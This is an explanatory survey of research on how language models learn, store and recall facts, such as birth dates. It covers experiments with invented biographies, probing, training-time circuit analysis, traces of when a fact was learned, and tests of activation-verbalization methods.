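Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, gave 100,000 invented people a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew every attribute at random except the work city, which follows from the employer. The birth years run from 1900 to 2099 and every month has 28 days, so there are 67,200 possible dates. The names are unrelated to the attributes, so a model can't use them to guess the answers in the way BERT guessed people's native languages.

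Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence comes from a pool of about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning teaches the model which attribute to give in answer to each kind of question, but the answers for the test half appear only in the biographies.

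With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. The same facts became far easier to extract when the researchers varied the biographies:

| Biographies in training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One per person, shuffled sentences | 4.4% |
| Five per person, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
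| Five per person, same sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Birth dates were a partial exception. The model in the first row got 33% of them right, probably because the date always came straight after the name. Birth dates account for 5.5 of the 9.7 points, and always answering "New York" for the work city would add about 2.3 more, so the model extracted almost nothing else. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Fine-tuning that left most weights unchanged helped only slightly, so the model had not simply forgotten the biographies.

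To find out where the model stored the attributes, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted probes just before each of the six attributes in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer scored about 2% until the last token before the employer's name, where it scored nearly 100%. The model was apparently predicting the employer from earlier details, such as the birth date and the university, which a question that gives only a name doesn't supply. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly just before the first one appeared.

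Other probes, which were given only the name, did well on roughly the same datasets where the model did well on the question test. But for birth dates, both kinds of probe predicted only the month, the first token of the date, so they don't show whether the year was available at the name. Both could also adjust the model's token vectors slightly, which made them more flexible than an ordinary linear probe.

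Meng et al. and Geva et al. had traced recall in pretrained models to the last token of the subject. Results from planted facts suggest that a model learns to store facts there only if its training text is varied enough. A pretrained model might therefore store the date of a famous war at the last token of the war's name, but link a date that appeared in only one training document to the words around it.

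Not every fact needs varied text, though. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about these added people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into training from the start also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

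### Using a birth date

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model can use a date it has learned. They started from models that gave nearly every birth date correctly after training on the reworded and shuffled biographies.

Such a model could still do poorly when asked only for the birth year. The biographies write dates as month, day and year, so during training the model always predicted the year right after seeing the month and day. Similarly, a model that had seen the date of Lincoln's death only as "April 15, 1865" might fail to complete "Lincoln died in the year".

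The researchers also fine-tuned models to say whether someone was born in an even month, and which of two people was born later in the year, regardless of birth year. Some models answered directly, while others first wrote down the month or months. The table gives accuracy on people whose questions were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Question | People in fine-tuning | Guessing | Direct answer | Months written first |
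|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Later in the year? | 10,000 | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% |
| Later in the year? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |

A model that had the month available should need few examples to learn which of the twelve months are even and which are odd. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently manipulate stored knowledge without writing it down. The last two columns show that models can learn to answer directly for months, but only with a surprising amount of training. For rankings of the 100 majors, direct answers stayed close to chance even after 2.5 million examples.

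The models could almost never name a person from a birth date, or even from all six attributes, unless attributes came before the name in the biographies.

As an illustration, the researchers asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two celebrities was born first. It answered correctly 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that people in the second group appear less often in its training data, though birth dates within one decade are also closer together and so harder to compare.

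### Three phases of learning a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed recall while it developed. They used similar biographies but never repeated one, and tested each person with sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person. They measured the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct text, on the words that state an attribute. A model that knows how common each value is, but nothing about individuals, can do no better than

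$$L_{\text{no knowledge}} = -\sum_{a} p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

where *p*(*a*) is the share of people with value *a*. If birth years were spread evenly over 200 years, this would be ln 200, or about 5.3. A lower loss on the year would show that the model had learned something about particular people.

Their main model, with eight layers, quickly reached this baseline and then stopped improving for a long time. It began to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the birth date stays the same.

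The attention patterns changed during the plateau, though the loss hardly did. Zucchet and colleagues saved these patterns at various points in one model's training and imposed them on a second model while it trained from scratch. Patterns from after the plateau eliminated the second model's plateau. With patterns from the first thousand steps, the second model learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, probably because the first model at that stage was attending to words such as "born" and learning only which answers are common.

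They attribute the plateau to how training corrects errors. Until the model attends to the name when it predicts a birth date, the correction for a wrong date goes mostly to irrelevant tokens, and the MLPs that process the name learn little from it. The path from name to answer would therefore have to form before the model could learn the facts. Networks that use recurrence instead of attention went through the same phases, so attention heads can't be essential to the pattern. The argument about misdirected corrections could still apply to both kinds of network.

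#### Common and rare people

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the *i*-th most common person proportional to

$$i^{-\alpha}$$

Everyone appears equally often when α is 0, while at 0.7 the most common person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, presumably because a few frequently seen people were enough to establish the path from name to answer, but the model then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge. This result may also partly explain why, in Allen-Zhu and Li's work, well-documented people made facts about the others easier to recall.

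#### Confident answers about strangers

As soon as the model began to learn individual facts, it also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, though it was less confident about them than about people who were. A confident birth date therefore doesn't prove that the training data included the person.

Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the model also lost much of what it had learned about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network without attention showed the same kind of loss, so the damage was probably in the MLPs.

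### Recall circuits during OLMo's training

Tigges and colleagues followed the year-span circuit through saved versions of Pythia. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) similarly followed factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. They compared the final model with 40 snapshots from the first third of training. Their test used 160 facts in ten relations, such as capitals, headquarters and film directors, and none of the answers was a date.

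For each token, they worked backwards from the prediction and kept the connections that contributed more than a set amount. This gave them a circuit for every token. They then scored each component *c* by how often it belonged to these circuits:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{1}{|T_f|}\sum_{t \in T_f} c_{ft}$$

Here *c*<sub>ft</sub> is 1 if the component is in the circuit for token *t* of fact *f*, and 0 otherwise. The set of facts *F* and the tokens *T*<sub>f</sub> depend on the role:

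| Role | Tokens counted | Facts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| General | The whole sentence | All |
| Entity | Subject and answer | All |
| Relation-answer | Answer | Those of one relation |
| Fact-answer | Answer | A single fact |

Each head received the first role in this list for which it scored above 0.1. For MLPs, the threshold was 0.9. Heads and MLPs that didn't exceed their threshold for any role counted as inactive.

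During training, the number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, while fact-answer heads did so only 48% of the time. Most MLPs began as general. Many became relation-answer MLPs around when accuracy passed 80%, but specialised MLPs usually returned to the general role later.

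Hakimi and colleagues interpret this as the model building broad components first and then specialising, with MLPs changing less. Their definitions explain some of the contrast. They acknowledge that an MLP is likely to contribute to almost every token because it contains thousands of neurons. The fact-answer role can depend on a single fact. In a relation with 17 facts and one-token answers, a head in the circuit for one answer scores 1/17, or 0.06, for the relation and counts as fact-answer. If it joins a second circuit, its score doubles to 0.12 and it counts as relation-answer, although its computation may barely have changed.

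The fact-answer heads in the last snapshot also overlapped little with those in the final model (0.2, where 1 means identical sets). But the model had trained on 838 billion tokens at the last snapshot and 2.7 trillion by the end, so the low overlap is weak evidence of how fast the roles change.

Accuracy on places reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens, and accuracy on people's names after about 293 billion. The researchers suggest that names took longer because there are more well-known people than places to choose between. By that reasoning, years should be fairly easy because few are plausible, although each year is the answer to a great many questions. The first snapshot came after 20 billion tokens, so the study can't show whether OLMo had an early plateau like the one in Zucchet and colleagues' small models.

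### Traces of when a model learned something

A model's activations may also carry information about when it learned a fact, which is different from the date the fact is about. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested this with facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced every name with an alias such as "sjdhf" so the model could not use what it already knew. They divided the aliases into six sets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one set after another, with five passes over each.

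They then asked the model about each alias in a form not used in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six sets lay along one direction, in the order the model had been trained on them. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart.

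Training the model again on one of the earlier sets moved that set to the "most recent" end, so the direction does not simply reflect when an alias first appeared in training. Training longer on a set also moved it towards that end.

#### Simpler explanations

The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the researchers shuffled its labels, used a model without fine-tuning, or trained the model on all six sets mixed together from the start. The result therefore depends on the order of training, but the probe might detect that order only through a simple side effect, such as larger activations or more confident predictions for recent aliases.

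To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model fine-tuned in two stages. They computed six statistics for each activation, including its size and its largest value, and sorted the aliases into bins by all six at once. They discarded aliases until every bin held equal numbers from both stages, and fitted new probes. At most token positions, these probes did about as well as probes fitted to equally small random samples. Balancing seven measures of the model's next-token predictions, including its confidence, gave a similar result. Balancing measures taken from sampled continuations lowered accuracy by a few points at most positions.

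Forgetting is harder to rule out. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly damages what a model knows about earlier ones, so the probe might partly detect how well the model still remembers an alias. If forgetting were the only cause, further training on all the sets together should remove the signal. After 30 passes over the mixed data, the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63%. Something other than forgetting may therefore contribute to the signal, but its effect could be much weaker than the probe's original accuracy would imply.

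After separate training on the task, a model could also identify which of two stages an alias came from, with 79.8% accuracy on aliases left out of that training. The model can evidently learn to access this information, but the researchers don't claim that it uses the information in ordinary answers.

### Describing activations in words

Invented facts can also test methods for studying activations. Some of these methods use a second language model, the describing model, to put a target model's activations into words. Patchscopes inserts one of the target's activations into a prompt for the describing model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about activations from a whole text. If the describing model correctly names the currency of the United States, the target's activations may have contained the answer, or they may have contained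 only "United States" and the describing model may have supplied "dollar" itself.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with a describing model that saw only the target model's input text, not its activations. The comparison used six relations from earlier evaluations, including the currencies of countries and the sports of athletes. The target and describing models came from the same original model.

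| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

A model can therefore score well on these questions without any access to the target's activations. In a second test, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the six relations, so a model that describes activations could succeed just by recovering the input text.

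#### Facts that only the target has learned

The researchers then fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people and interviews with them, without teaching these facts to the describing model. In one version, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third also used made-up words for the names and attributes. The table gives accuracy for the person's country with Llama.

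| Version | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is weak evidence that the describing model read the target's activations, because the name contains a clue and the result does not hold up in the shuffled version, which removes it. The shuffled version is also better evidence than the zeros in the last row because it uses real countries, whereas a describing model may be unable to produce a made-up country's name even if the activations point to it. On shuffled facts, the describing model's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned, even though it was given the target's activations.

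When the target had learned the made-up facts, teaching them to the describing model as well raised its scores to an average of 35% with Patchscopes and 24% with LIT. When only the describing model had learned them, the averages were 37% and 27%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten values and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. A linear probe on the target's activations also reached only 18 to 38%, so the facts may not have been easy to read there.

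The same control would work for dates. A researcher could teach a target model that an invented war ended in 1743 and ask an untrained describing model for the year. If the describing model answered 1743 much more often for this target than for one taught a different year, the answer would have to come from the activations.

### From invented people to the American Civil War

Small models trained on biographies differ from models pretrained on web text in ways that affect these results. Allen-Zhu and Li usually gave everyone in a dataset the same number of biographies. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) does the same, but notes that uneven exposure and some junk text might be closer to real data. Zucchet and colleagues found that uneven exposure changes how quickly a model learns to recall. Web text also mixes questions with prose, much like the training that gave 86.6% accuracy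 from single biographies. A pretrained model is therefore more likely to be completely unable to extract a memorised date for an obscure event than for the end of a famous war.

Some evidence supports the broader distinction between storing a fact and being able to recall it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that other researchers confirmed their results in a pretrained Llama-7B, and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) cites researchers who argue that even frontier models have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. Neither source shows that large models store facts in the same places as the small ones.

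Planting new facts in a pretrained model, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, is a compromise. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) takes this approach with contradictory biographies of invented people, then repeats the test with real facts, including some that change over time. But the model already has circuits for recall when it learns the planted facts, and learning them can damage older knowledge. It may therefore hold them differently from 1865, which probably appeared throughout its training.

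Invented birth dates are also unusually arbitrary. Nothing else about Anya Briar Forger makes 1996 more likely than 1926, so a model has to learn the date itself. But the end of the American Civil War is associated with Lincoln, slavery and other events of the 1860s, which are clues to its date. Experiments with random dates can't show how much a pretrained model relies on such associations when it answers 1865.
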